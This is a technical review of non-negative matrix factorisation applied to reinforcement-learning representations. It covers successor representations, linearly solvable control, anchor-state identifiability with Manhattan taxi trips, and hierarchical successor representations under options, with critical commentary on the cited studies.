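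Such a problem has passive dynamics P, which describe how the agent drifts if it makes no effort. Usually this is a uniform random walk. Instead of choosing an action, the agent chooses its own probabilities for the next state. It pays λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those probabilities and P, a cost that is zero for drifting and grows as the agent steers. The episode ends at a terminal state, which pays a final reward. If R(s) is the reward in state s, the optimal value is

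V(s) = R(s) + λ log Σ P(s, s′) exp(V(s′)/λ)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. With the desirability z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ), this becomes

z(s) = exp(R(s)/λ) Σ P(s, s′) z(s′)

which is linear in z. The agent's best probability of moving from s to s′ is proportional to P(s, s′)z(s′), so it steers towards desirable states.

In the example with two exits, let λ = 1 and R = 0, and let drifting lead to each exit with probability ½. Suppose the left exit gives a reward of 0 and the right exit gives minus infinity. The agent must then raise its probability of leaving by the left exit from ½ to 1, which incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69. Its value is −0.69 and its desirability is ½. The task with only the right exit open also has desirability ½. When both exits give a reward of 0, the agent can drift without penalty, so its value is 0 and its desirability is 1, the sum of the desirabilities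 for the two single-exit tasks.

The same rule holds for any set of tasks that share P and R and differ only in their final rewards. If a new task's exponentiated final rewards q are a weighted sum of those of old tasks, q = Qw, then its solution is z = Zw, where the columns of Z are the old solutions. Adding two tasks gives the task of reaching either goal, whichever is easier to reach, not the task of visiting both. Saxe and colleagues showed this with a simulated two-joint arm. The agent could combine its solutions for reaching single points to reach optimally into a rectangle immediately, without training on that task. A designer still had to choose the set of basic tasks and the structure of any higher-level plan.

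### A factorisation in place of the designer

Earle and colleagues replace the designer's choice of tasks with a factorisation. They collect the desirability functions of many tasks as the columns of Z, with one row per state, and look for

Z ≈ DW, with D ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

D takes the place of Φ, so each of its K columns is a factor over states. Each column of W is the code for one task and gives the amount of each factor in that task's solution. The method uses NMF rather than principal component analysis because the solutions are exponentials, which are never negative. It measures error with the divergence that Lee and Seung proposed for counts.

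Z is closely related to the SR. Suppose every state has the same reward R, the agent's drift ends the episode from any state with the same small probability ε, and the set contains one task for each state as the only goal. Solving the linear equation then gives a constant times the SR of the passive walk, with discount factor γ = (1 − ε)exp(R/λ). *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a matrix from the same framework, the default representation:

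[diag(exp(−r/λ)) − P]⁻¹

It also gives optimal values through linear equations. If all states have the same reward r, it equals exp(r/λ) times the SR with γ = exp(r/λ). Factoring the solutions to all single-goal tasks can therefore amount to factoring the SR of a random walk, which leads to the same ambiguity as in the five-state example. Earle and colleagues acknowledge that their factors are not unique.

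They read each part as the solution to a broader task, such as "get to this room". In the five-state world, this reading gives a reason to prefer AC to A. The first column of AC solves a task in which the agent may stop anywhere in room A and the door counts half. The first column of A solves no task, because it gives the door a desirability of ½ and state 4 a desirability of zero. The agent can walk from state 4 to the door, so the linear equation requires state 4 to have a positive desirability. The sparser factors therefore look more like rooms but do not correspond to a task, and NMF does not require them to.

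### Rooms, passengers and quadrants

The main test environment was a floor plan of sixteen rooms arranged in four quadrants. Earle and colleagues factored its solutions with K = 4, 9 and 16 and drew the parts over the plan. With K = 16, each part covered one room. With smaller K, the parts covered larger regions and together covered roughly the whole building. The same three values of K also gave regions in a second, snake-shaped floor plan.

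The next test was the taxi domain, a standard problem in which most of the structure is not spatial. A taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid, and a passenger is either at one of four marked places or in the taxi, which makes 25 × 5 = 125 states. With K = 5, four of the parts each covered all the states with the passenger waiting at a particular place, wherever the taxi was. The fifth covered the states with the passenger in the taxi and was strongest near the centre of the grid. To carry a passenger from place A to place B, the agent would first give weight to the part for "in the taxi" and then to the part for "at B".

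These parts can be explained in the same way as the rooms. While the passenger waits at A, the taxi can drive freely among 25 states, but it can leave that group only by picking the passenger up. The pick-up is therefore a kind of doorway, although it is an action rather than a place on the grid.

The error curve for the taxi domain bends at K = 5. The formal rule that Earle and colleagues propose is to pick the smallest K for which adding another part reduces the error by less than the previous part did. Taken literally, this rule is too weak because a steadily flattening curve satisfies it from the start, so a person has to look for the bend. In his doctoral thesis, *Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Earle (2019) plotted the curve for a four-room grid with 104 states and found two marked drops, at K = 4 and K = 12, so an analyst who did not know the floor plan would have had two candidates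 for K. He attributes the first drop to the rooms and the second to a statistical threshold on the singular values.

Repeating the procedure builds a hierarchy. The sixteen parts of the large floor plan become the states of a second decision problem, and an agent in cell s moves up to part k with a probability proportional to D(s, k). Earle and colleagues solved this smaller problem for many tasks, factored the solutions with K = 4, and got the four quadrants. The agent can then choose a quadrant at the top level, a room at the middle level, and individual steps at the bottom level. The researchers still set K and the frequency of moves between levels by hand.

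They also factored a ring of 256 states over several levels. The lower levels gave short arcs and the higher levels gave long ones, which they present as a sensible result. But a plain ring has no rooms or bottlenecks. If the passive walk and the tasks treat all states alike, rotating every part by one state fits equally well, so the boundaries between the arcs are arbitrary. A localised part therefore does not show that the environment has a region there. The result for the sixteen rooms is more convincing because the parts stop at walls, and NMF was not given the walls as input.

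### Why the parts are rooms, and how to recover the doors

Many older methods for finding subgoals look for doorways, for example by counting how many shortest paths pass through each state. In a factorisation of task solutions, a doorway is only one goal among many. The goals inside a room all have similar solutions in states outside it, because the agent must first reach that room. One part for the room can account for most of what the columns for those solutions share, whereas a part for the door alone would reduce the error in few columns.

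The doors still affect the codes. Let w_s be the code of the task whose single goal is state s. The codes of two goals in the same room are similar, and they change quickly between one room and the next. Earle and colleagues measure this change with

g(s) = Σᵢ p(i, s)‖wᵢ − w_s‖²

where p(i, s) is the probability of moving from s to state i under the passive dynamics. It is the average squared change in the code over one step from s.

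In the five-state world, the best approximation of M with two factors, with A as the factor matrix, gives the codes below.

| Goal state | Code w_s | Probability that the next state has another code | g(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (room A) | (2.89, 1.11) | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Door (3) | (2.00, 2.00) | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 4 or 5 (room B) | (1.11, 2.89) | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The squared distance between the door's code and either room's code is 1.59. The agent steps from state 1 to the door with probability 0.2, so g(1) = 0.2 × 1.59 = 0.32. It steps from the door into one of the rooms with probability 0.8, so g(3) = 0.8 × 1.59 = 1.28. So g is four times as large at the door as at state 1, although neither part peaks at the door.

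This factor of four is the same for every exact factorisation of the approximated table into two parts, because the door's code lies halfway between the codes of the two rooms and a change of basis keeps it halfway. The doorway is therefore a more reliable finding than the sharpness of the rooms, which depends on the factorisation. With three or more parts, the factor can vary because a change of basis can stretch the distance across one boundary more than across another.

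In the four-room grid, Earle compared g with a count of the shortest paths through each state, and the doorways stood out in both. He calls the match only approximate, because the path count depends only on the floor plan, while g also depends on the tasks.

### How the tasks and K shape the parts

The set of tasks can change the parts even when the building stays the same. In the four-room grid, Earle made goals in the left half ten times as likely as goals in the right half, and the parts shifted to the left. They also shifted when he made the agent drift to the right. In the extreme case where states 1 and 2 are the only goals in the five-state world, their two columns in M − I are identical, so a single part reproduces both and room B has no part of its own.

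Earle regards this dependence as an advantage, since an agent with limited memory should keep more detail about the tasks it meets most often. But it makes a map harder to read, because a missing room may mean that the agent's map lacks it, or only that few of the chosen tasks had goals there.

Changing K also changes all the parts, whereas the first four eigenvectors stay the same when an analyst asks for a fifth. NMF with K = 5 redistributes the whole environment over five parts instead of adding one to the four found at K = 4. A label such as "north-west quadrant" therefore applies only to one run with one value of K, and the analyst has to check it again after every change.

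The evidence that the parts are rooms is visual. Earle and colleagues showed the parts on the floor plan but did not measure their overlap with the rooms or report how much the parts varied between random starts. They also obtained Z by solving tasks in environments whose structure they knew, so the parts describe correct solutions, and an agent's learned features may not match them.

In Earle's thesis, an agent in the four-room grid had to reach each of the four corners in turn. When it knew a new task's final rewards, it started from the best available blend of its parts. It performed better as the number of parts rose from 2 to 4 to 12, and even 4 parts gave it a large advantage over starting from scratch. When it had to find the reward by itself, 4 parts worked better than 12 or 52. With few parts, one visit to an unrewarded cell led the agent to avoid the whole room, which speeds up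 the search if rewards cluster in rooms. The parts are clearly useful, but the best number of parts depends on what the agent uses them for, so performance doesn't show how many regions the map really has.

### From regions to stretches of behaviour

Later researchers have applied the idea to recordings of what an agent does. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, used sequential NMF, in which each part is a pattern that lasts several time steps. Their table X has one column per time step, containing the state and the action. The approximation is

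X(d, t) ≈ Σⱼ Σₗ O(d, j, l) H(j, t − l)

where O(d, j, l) is the value of variable d at step l of pattern j, and H(j, t) marks whether pattern j starts at time t. One penalty pushes the entries of H towards 0 or 1 and another keeps the starts few, which discourages the method from cutting one subtask into many small pieces. A third penalises patterns that explain the same stretch of data.

Qiu and colleagues generated some of the data themselves, so they could check the boundaries their method found against the true ones. On sequences made of three-step colour patterns, the method had an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means no missed or false boundaries. A competing method, LOVE, had scored 0.91, but the comparison is uneven because they took that score from the LOVE paper and ran their own method on simpler data, with each colour reduced to a number.

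The researchers also recorded 100 drives along two routes that cross twice. The method split each drive into three stretches at the crossings. A crossing is similar to a doorway because the driver's next action there depends on which route the driver is following. In a simulated kitchen, a robot agent learned from demonstrations of two four-step tasks, with steps such as moving the kettle and then turning on a burner. Using the extracted subtasks, it earned higher returns on new combinations of steps than agents trained with three other imitation methods, including on a five-step task.

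Qiu and colleagues gave the method the true number of subtasks, though they expect an upper bound to be enough. The parts it finds describe the demonstrator's behaviour, which does not necessarily reveal an internal map.

Other work again starts from the agent's predictions. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, the agent learns M from its own exploration, possibly with gaps, and the clustering step then groups its states. Yu and Lengyel changed the predictions by letting the agent follow options, then factored them. The resulting factors peak at doorways.

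## Factoring Manhattan taxi trips: when the factors are unique

Earle and colleagues found parts that match rooms, but they had no guarantee that a different set of parts would not fit equally well. Duan, Ke and Wang (2018), in *State Aggregation Learning from Markov Transition Data*, prove that the factors of the one-step transition matrix P are unique if each part has at least one state that belongs to no other part. In their main example, they factored transitions from a record of Manhattan taxi trips, not from a trained agent. The theorem matters for agents because P also determines an agent's successor representation (SR), so one can work out what happens to the condition when the SR is factored instead.

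### Trips through hidden groups

Duan and colleagues divide the city into cells and treat each cell as a state. A trip from its pick-up cell to its drop-off cell is one step of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Their model, soft state aggregation, adds r hidden groups. A trip that starts in cell i first picks group k with probability U(i, k). It then picks its drop-off cell j from that group's list with probability V(j, k). Adding up over the groups gives

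P(i, j) = U(i, 1)V(j, 1) + … + U(i, r)V(j, r), or P = UVᵀ

Each row of U and each column of V sums to 1. This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) with Φ = U, H = Vᵀ and K = r, and the five-state world with two rooms and a door follows the same model. "Soft" means a cell can divide its trips among several groups. In hard aggregation, each cell belongs to one group, and all cells in a group have identical rows in P.

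The model assumes that the destination depends on the pick-up cell only through the group. This is plausible for taxis, which can go from any part of the city to any other. It fails for an agent that walks across a grid one cell at a time, because two cells in the same room have different neighbours and therefore different rows in P. A few groups can fit such an agent's P only roughly.

### One anchor state per group

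Non-negativity alone does not make U and V unique, so Duan and colleagues add a condition on anchor states, which they define in two ways:

- An aggregation anchor of group k is a state with U(i, k) = 1. Every trip that starts there goes through group k, so one could call it a departure anchor.
- A disaggregation anchor of group k is a state with V(j, k) > 0 and V(j, s) = 0 for every other group s. Only trips through group k end there, which makes it an arrival anchor.

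A cell can be one without being the other. For example, a museum might receive trips from only one group, while its visitors leave for all parts of the city.

If P has rank r and every group has at least one arrival anchor, U and V are unique up to the order of the groups. The same holds if every group has a departure anchor instead. One anchor per group is enough, however mixed the other cells are. Duan and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work on NMF by Donoho and Stodden.

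If cell j is an arrival anchor of group k, then column j of P is column k of U times the number V(j, k), so the group's membership profile appears in P, up to scale. Every other column is a non-negative mixture of the r groups' profiles. Since P has rank r, no profile is a mixture of the others, so the anchor columns are the only ones that cannot be made by mixing different columns.

The uniqueness guarantee covers only factorisations with arrival anchors, which the theorem assumes. A pair of factors without them may reproduce P equally well.

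### From singular vectors to the corners of a simplex

Nobody knows P exactly, so the algorithm starts from a table of trip counts, where row i, column j holds the number of trips from cell i to cell j. It divides each column by the square root of its total, to keep busy destinations from dominating, and computes the r leading right singular vectors. Apart from noise and the scaling, these vectors span the same space as the columns of V. But each vector mixes several groups with positive and negative weights, so the algorithm still has to separate the groups.

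To do so, it gives each drop-off cell r coordinates, one from each singular vector. Without noise, all the points lie in a cone with r edges, one for each group. An arrival anchor lies on an edge because only one group contributes to it. Busier anchors lie farther along their edge, and one with a hundred times as many arrivals as another in its group lies ten times as far out. The algorithm removes this difference by dividing each cell's coordinates by its first one, which is always positive. All the anchors of a group then land on the same point. The first coordinate is now 1 for every cell, so r − 1 coordinates remain.

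With three groups, we can draw each cell as a dot in a triangle. The dot is a weighted average of the three corners, and the weights show how much each group contributes to arrivals in that cell. A cell that receives trips from all three groups lies inside the triangle, and a cell that receives trips from two lies on the side between their corners. An anchor receives trips from only one group, so its dot is at that group's corner. No dot can lie outside the triangle, because that would require a negative weight. With r groups, the triangle becomes a simplex, the corresponding shape with r corners in r − 1 dimensions.

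The next step is to find the corners. One standard method, the successive projection algorithm, restores the coordinate 1 and picks the point farthest from the origin. It then removes from every point its component in that direction, and repeats the picking and removing until it has r points. This works because the point of a simplex farthest from the origin is always a corner. Duan and colleagues used a different method, from work on estimating memberships in networks.

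After finding the corners, the algorithm expresses each cell's point as a weighted average of them. Noise can push a point slightly outside the simplex and make a weight negative. If so, the algorithm sets that weight to zero and rescales the rest. It then undoes the earlier scalings to get V and uses least squares to get U = PV(VᵀV)⁻¹, with P estimated from the counts. The algorithm reports a cell as an anchor if the cell's largest weight is within a small threshold of 1. The analyst chooses both this threshold and r.

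### Ten groups and their landmarks

Duan and colleagues took about 11 million yellow cab trips from January 2016, mapped onto 1,922 cells, and factored the data with r = 4 and r = 10. With ten groups, the anchor regions coincided with well-known places, such as Times Square, the museum area on Park Avenue and the World Trade Center. The algorithm received only trip counts, not coordinates or place names. Heat maps of the singular vectors showed no clear patterns, but the algorithm computes the groups from those same vectors, so almost all of the gain in readability comes from the change of basis.

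A group can span separate regions. One list of drop-offs had separate peaks at Penn Station and a ferry terminal, which Duan and colleagues attribute to a particular set of passengers. A part can therefore be readable without being confined to one area, if it stands for a purpose that people pursue in several places.

The landmarks are weaker evidence for the anchor assumption than they seem. A corner finder returns ten corners for any table if the analyst asks for ten, and the cells nearest to those corners then look like anchors. Manhattan has many landmarks, and Duan and colleagues did not test how often busy cells picked in some other way would also match landmarks.

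### How much data the method needs

They also proved bounds on the error in U and V when the data are a single long trajectory. With n transitions between p states, the bound for V is proportional to √(pr/n), apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. The bound also grows with the square root of the mixing time, which is the number of steps before the chain's state barely depends on where it started. The bound for U is larger by a factor of r^1.5, or about 32 for ten groups.

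These bounds apply once n exceeds a constant times p^1.5 × r × the mixing time. For the taxi data, p^1.5 × r is about 840,000, well below the 11 million trips. This is encouraging but does not establish that the bounds apply, because the theory does not specify the constant and assumes that all cells are about equally busy. With enough data, the algorithm also finds the exact set of anchors with high probability, provided that no other state is too close to being an anchor.

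In simulations with 1,000 states and six groups, the error fell at the predicted rate. Duan and colleagues gave each group 25 to 100 anchors, so the simulations tested the algorithm only where its assumption was true.

### A driver with soft districts

The last experiment used the factors as features for a reinforcement-learning agent. A simulated taxi driver chose which direction to drive from each location and tried to maximise the day's revenue. The learned policy earned $230.57 a day with 27 estimated columns of U as state features, and $209.14, about 9% less, with a hand-picked division into 27 New York districts.

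The comparison changes two things at once, because the districts are chosen by hand and have sharp boundaries. It also does not show that the anchored basis helped, because the pick-up singular vectors span nearly the same space as the columns of U.

### Penalising the number of parts

Duan and Wang also studied the January 2016 trips with other co-authors, without assuming anchors. In *Adaptive Low-Nonnegative-Rank Approximation for State Aggregation of Markov Chains*, Duan and colleagues look for a transition matrix X that fits the counts and has a small non-negative rank. They would like to minimise

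error(X) + λ · (non-negative rank of X)

but the rank jumps between whole numbers, which makes the search hard. They replace it with the smallest possible value of ‖U₁‖‖V₁‖ + … + ‖Uₛ‖‖Vₛ‖ over all non-negative factorisations X = UVᵀ, where Uⱼ and Vⱼ are the columns of the two factors and s is their number. This is a convex function of X, and a larger λ leaves fewer parts.

The penalty replaces the choice of K with a choice of λ, and noise means that the user must also choose the threshold at which the algorithm treats columns as redundant. In a simulation with 1,000 states, ten true groups and ten million steps, the algorithm ended with 10 or 22 parts, depending on this threshold. The error was almost the same in both cases.

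The taxi analysis kept 2,017 cells and 7.5 million trips. Because the factors are not unique without anchors, it clustered the cells by their rows in U instead of interpreting each column separately. For a narrow range of λ, this divided Manhattan into six to nine coherent regions that agree with its lower, midtown and upper parts. Clusters from singular vectors were more scattered on the map. Clustering the rows is less sensitive to the choice of basis, but it gives each cell only one label.

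### What happens to anchors in the SR

An agent's SR adds up the transitions over many steps, and this changes which anchors survive. As in the five-state world, P = UVᵀ leads to

M − I = UCVᵀ, with C = γ(I − γVᵀU)⁻¹

If every group can eventually lead to every other, C has no zeros, and multiplying a factor by it destroys that factor's anchors.

| Table | Φ | H | Departure anchors | Arrival anchors |
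|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | U | Vᵀ | Present | Present |
| M − I | U | CVᵀ | Present | Gone |
| M − I | UC | Vᵀ | Gone | Present |

The table assumes that P has anchors of both kinds. No factorisation of M − I with two or more parts can have both kinds for every part. If state i belongs to part k alone, its row in M − I is a multiple of row k of H. The agent can get from i to every state, so neither row has zeros. If every part has such a state, H has no zeros and therefore no arrival anchors.

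The anchor assumption therefore makes the factors of the SR unique, but which factors the analyst gets depends on whether they assume departure or arrival anchors. Departure anchors give U and arrival anchors give UC, the same two readings as in the five-state world. An analyst who has reason to believe that P has both kinds doesn't have to choose. They can find U by searching for corners among the rows of M − I, find V by searching among its columns, and then find C with a least-squares fit.

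Noise makes this harder as the agent looks further ahead. In the five-state world, the second singular value is 80% of the first in P, but only 29% in M − I with γ = 0.9 and 4% with γ = 0.99. The corners move closer together, so small errors in the learned SR can hide them. But a high γ also helps a low-rank model fit the SR of a grid-walking agent, because it gives more weight to the smooth profiles that a few parts can capture.

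### How to check for anchors

If the corner finder picks its corners from the data points, each chosen state becomes an anchor by construction, so finding pure states in the output is not evidence that anchors exist. The negative weights, before the algorithm sets them to zero, are a better check because they show which points lie outside the simplex. If anchors exist and the corners are right, all other points lie inside it except for noise. If there are no anchors, some points will usually lie well outside it, whichever data points the analyst chooses as corners.

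This check cannot fail with two groups, because the points lie on a line and its two ends are always corners. With three or more groups it can fail, as it would for the square of points in the corridor example. A table that passes may have anchors, but the corners for its true groups may also lie farther out, where there are no states.

A weaker condition can also make the factors unique. In the triangle picture, the dots need not reach the corners, but the region they span must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) states the condition precisely for any number of parts. If both factors satisfy it, the factorisation is unique among all non-negative ones with the same number of parts, whereas the one-sided anchor theorem shows uniqueness only among factorisations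 with anchors.

Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, but it requires each part to be exactly zero in at least r − 1 states, which is easy to test. If the factors also pass a second quick test, Gillis and Luce check the condition with a commercial solver, which took a few seconds on average for synthetic factors with up to ten parts and 100 states. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) calls the condition fairly mild, because random factors with 500 rows and r − 1 zeros per column nearly always satisfied it. Real factors may satisfy it less often, since their zeros cluster by region. Many of Gillis and Luce's random factors with only five states per part also failed.

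The weaker condition does not help with two rooms. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) notes that with two parts it is the same as having anchors, so the SR of a connected environment cannot satisfy it on both sides. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) gives a criterion that, for ordinary tables, holds exactly when both factors have anchors, so the SR cannot meet that either. With three parts, the table can be positive everywhere while both factors have zeros. This happens if each row of Φ and each column of H uses two of the three parts, because any row and column then share at least one. The analyst has to check whether a particular SR has such factors.

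When only one factor is well scattered, analysts can choose the smallest simplex that contains all the points. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) proves that this method approximately recovers the true factors from noisy data if the points are scattered somewhat more widely than the circle requires. The noise it can tolerate falls to zero as the scatter shrinks to that requirement. In the best case, where there are anchors, the error grows only in proportion to the noise. The method picks the same reading as departure anchors when applied to the rows of M − I, and the other reading when applied to the columns.

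All these results require at least one non-negative factor, and a deep agent's successor features often contain negative values. Semi-non-negative factorisation allows negative values in the data and in the other factor, and *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives the first necessary and sufficient condition for its factors to be unique.

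## Factoring a hierarchical successor representation: factors at doorways

Yu and Lengyel changed the table of predictions before factoring it. Their table, the hierarchical successor representation (HSR), counts the visits that an agent expects to make when it can follow options as well as take single steps. In a four-room grid, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) of the HSR gave sparse factors that are strong at doorways, and agents that used these factors as features learned new tasks quickly. NMF of the ordinary successor representation (SR) of the same grid gave poor features. This is the fullest study of the method so far, but it does not show whether the factors are strong at doorways because of the floor plan, the options or the way visits are counted.

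### Counting visits under options

An agent with options makes decisions at two levels. In state s, it samples an option from a high-level policy μ. It then follows the option's own policy until the option ends, and samples again from μ. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step.

The expected visits split into those made during the current option and those made afterwards. Let B(s, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to s′ before the current option ends, averaged over the options that μ might pick in s. If the option ends in state x after τ steps, everything that follows is discounted by γ^τ. Let G(s, x) be the expected value of that discount, counting zero whenever the option ends somewhere other than x. From x the agent expects M(x, s′) further visits to s′, so

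M(s, s′) = B(s, s′) + Σₓ G(s, x)M(x, s′)

In matrix form this is M = B + GM. Moving GM to the left gives (I − G)M = B, and therefore

M = (I − G)⁻¹B

The inverse exists because every option lasts at least one step, so each row of G sums to at most γ. This bound also means that repeatedly replacing M with B + GM converges to the correct M from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the agent has only single actions, then B = I and G = γP, and the formula gives the ordinary SR.

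Suppose the five states from the earlier example are cells in a row, with the door in the middle, and the agent moves one cell per step. Its three options are to walk to the door, to the left end or to the right end. At the door it picks each end with probability ½, and anywhere else it walks to the door. Starting in cell 1, it reaches cell 2 after one step and the door after two. With γ = 0.9, the first row of B is (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0), and the only non-zero entry in the first row of G is 0.81, for the door. So the visits expected from cell 1 are (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) plus 0.81 times the visits expected from the door.

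An agent could also learn an ordinary SR from the same walks by updating its table after every step, as in the first section, but that table would differ from the hierarchical one.

| Start | Table | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Door (3) | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Hierarchical | 1.95 | 2.82 | 2.36 | 1.92 | 0.95 |
| Cell 1 | Ordinary | 2.41 | 3.12 | 2.13 | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| Door | Hierarchical | 1.18 | 2.37 | 2.91 | 2.37 | 1.18 |
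| Door | Ordinary | 1.07 | 2.37 | 3.13 | 2.37 | 1.07 |

The agent passes through cell 2 equally often in each direction. The step-by-step update uses only the current cell, so it treats both directions from cell 2 as equally likely, and its table is the same as for an agent moving at random along the row. The hierarchical table accounts for the fact that an agent that has set out for the door will get there, so it predicts more visits to the far side of the building.

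### From options to factors in three stages

To make the options in the first stage, Yu and Lengyel compute the SR of a random walk from the known floor plan and turn its leading singular vectors into eight eigenoptions, which climb to the peaks of each vector.

In the second stage, an agent learns a high-level policy for each of several pre-training tasks, which share the floor plan but have different goals. The researchers compute B and G for each policy, solve for M and average the results over the tasks. The average depends less on any one goal than a single policy's HSR does, although it still depends on which goals they include. In the third stage, they factorise this average using NMF with squared error and use the rows of Φ as state features.

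The researchers do most of this outside the agent whose features they then study. They need the full transition matrix for the first stage and solve for M exactly in the second. The factors are therefore parts of a table that the researchers built and gave to an agent, which makes the factors weaker evidence about maps that agents form for themselves. In one experiment the agents learned their tables during training, but they used whole rows as features, without factoring.

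### When the goal moves

That experiment tested how far the SR depends on the policy. The grid had 104 cells, and the agent started each episode in the same cell. It first learned to reach a goal 10 steps away, and then the goal moved to a cell 18 steps away. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. No eigenoption stopped at either goal, so no single option could solve the task. The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, here as a weighted sum of the state's features. The discount factor was 0.9, and each agent ran with 20 random seeds.

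The researchers compared three sets of features: a one-hot code with one feature per cell, the rows of the SR, and the rows of the HSR. All the agents could use the eight options. After the goal moved, agents with SR or HSR rows learned faster than those with the one-hot code. The agents with SR rows still lost much of their performance, while those with HSR rows adapted in far fewer episodes. The measure of transfer compared the number of episodes needed for the two goals, relative to the one-hot agent. A t-test on this measure gave p = 0.008, which with 20 runs per group corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations.

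Yu and Lengyel also compared each agent's table after the first goal with its table after the second, dividing the sum of squared changes by the sum of squared entries in the first table. The SR changed more than the HSR, by at least 1.1 standard deviations judging by the reported p-value. They then tried to rebuild the best possible values for both goals from features learned on the first goal alone. The SR and HSR did equally well for the first goal, but the HSR did better for the second.

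They attribute the stability to the broad strategy, such as going through a doorway into the next room, which stays the same across tasks while the best single steps vary. But a table of visits depends only on where the agent goes, so an agent with options and an agent without them have identical exact tables if they walk the same paths from every cell. Both tables must change when the paths change. Options can therefore make a table more stable only by changing the agent's paths or how it learns the table.

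The learning rule may well affect how stable each table looks. The SR agent updated its table after every step, including the steps within an option. The HSR agent updated only the row for the state where each option began, so the rows for cells it passed through did not change. This could make the HSR look stable simply because much of it was out of date. It could also make the HSR look less stable, because a table that starts at zero and learns slowly may still be changing a lot when the second goal is introduced. Comparing the exact tables for the two final policies would settle the question.

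A further experiment suggests that policy dependence explains only part of the advantage. Yu and Lengyel repeated the comparison using tables computed in advance and kept fixed, and the HSR agents again transferred better. Because these tables do not change when the goal moves, the advantage in this case must come from the shape of the features.

### Two ways of factoring three tables

The researchers prepared three tables for the factoring experiment: the SR of a random walk, an average SR over the pre-training tasks, and the average HSR over the same tasks. They took features from each table in three ways and measured how quickly an agent learned to reach the first goal.

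| Table | Whole rows | Singular vectors | NMF factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk SR | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Average SR | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Average HSR | Better than its singular vectors | Worse than NMF | Best of the factored features |

So the ranking of the two factoring methods reverses between the ordinary tables and the hierarchical one. The average SR is a useful control because it comes from the same pre-training goals as the HSR, and it shows that averaging over goal-directed policies is not enough to make NMF work.

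Yu and Lengyel argue that the reversal has two causes. In the ordinary SR, the states in a room have nearly the same row, so each room collapses almost to a single point. A few smooth singular vectors can then describe the whole table, while NMF has too little variation within a room to distinguish its parts. In the HSR, the states in a room are spread out but the rooms stay distinct, and the values change abruptly between regions. Smooth orthogonal vectors fit abrupt changes badly and leave ripples elsewhere, much like those that Mahadevan and Maggioni found around a sharp peak.

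Their evidence for the collapse is a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. The ordinary SR gives one tight cluster for each room. However, t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together and can distort other distances, so the rows in a tight cluster may not be nearly equal.

For the random-walk SR, a rough calculation suggests that differences within a room are more than half as strong as differences between rooms. In a closed room of 5 × 5 cells, the smoothest profile that distinguishes the left side from the right has an eigenvalue of about 0.90 in P. With γ = 0.9, its eigenvalue in M is 5.4. The profiles that distinguish whole rooms from one another have eigenvalues in M of about 9, and the maximum is 10. This makes sense because a random walk of ten steps typically ends only about three cells from its start, which is less than the width of a room.

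The collapse explanation may still be right for the average SR, since agents with a goal in another room all head for the same door. Lowering the discount factor γ would be a simple test, because it makes states in the same room easier to tell apart. If near-identical rows are the problem, NMF should then produce better features from the ordinary SR.

### Why features affect the speed of learning

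The researchers also argue that global signed features make values hard to learn, because raising the estimate in one room can lower it in another. The update rule shows when this happens. If the agent's estimate in state s is too low by δ, it moves its weights a small distance along the feature vector φ(s). With learning rate α, the estimate for the same action in another state s′ then changes by

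αδ φ(s) · φ(s′)

If the features are non-negative, this product is never negative, so raising one state's value never lowers another's. With signed features, it can raise or lower the other's value. If the features are local, the product is zero between distant states, so each update changes values only near the updated state.

This describes an advantage of NMF factors, but it does not explain all the results. The rows of the ordinary SR are also non-negative but made poor features, while the singular vectors of the same table made good features despite being signed.

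Some of the differences in learning speed could come from the scale of the features alone. By the formula, multiplying all the features by 10 makes every update to the values 100 times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. NMF does not fix the scale of Φ, and the appendix gives a single learning rate of 0.01 and no rule for scaling the features. Giving all feature vectors the same average length, or tuning the learning rate separately for each feature set, would remove this possibility.

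### 104 factors for 104 states

According to the appendix, the number of factors K was 104, the same as the number of states. This is surprising for a method that Yu and Lengyel present as a low-rank compression. With that many factors, the trivial factorisation Φ = I, H = M is exact, and its features are the one-hot code. The factorisation Φ = M, H = I is also exact, and its features are the whole rows of the table. Since both are exact, the factors cannot be identifiable, whatever anchor states the environment has.

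NMF run from a random start would probably return neither of these. In the published comparison, the HSR factors and the HSR rows gave different learning speeds, so the algorithm evidently did not return Φ = M. With 104 factors, many different factorisations reproduce the table almost perfectly, and the one NMF finds depends on where it starts and when it stops.

The singular vectors give a further reason to doubt that every learning experiment used K = 104. A full set of 104 singular vectors is orthonormal, so the product φ(s) · φ(s′) is 1 if s and s′ are the same cell and 0 otherwise. With these features and zero starting weights, an agent learns exactly like one with the one-hot code, whichever table the vectors come from. All three sets of singular vectors should therefore have performed alike. The reported p-values for comparing them with the HSR factors range from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁹,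 which suggests that the three sets performed differently. The researchers may have scaled the vectors by their singular values or used fewer of them. Either choice would change what the comparison means, and it is unclear from the description of the methods whether they did either.

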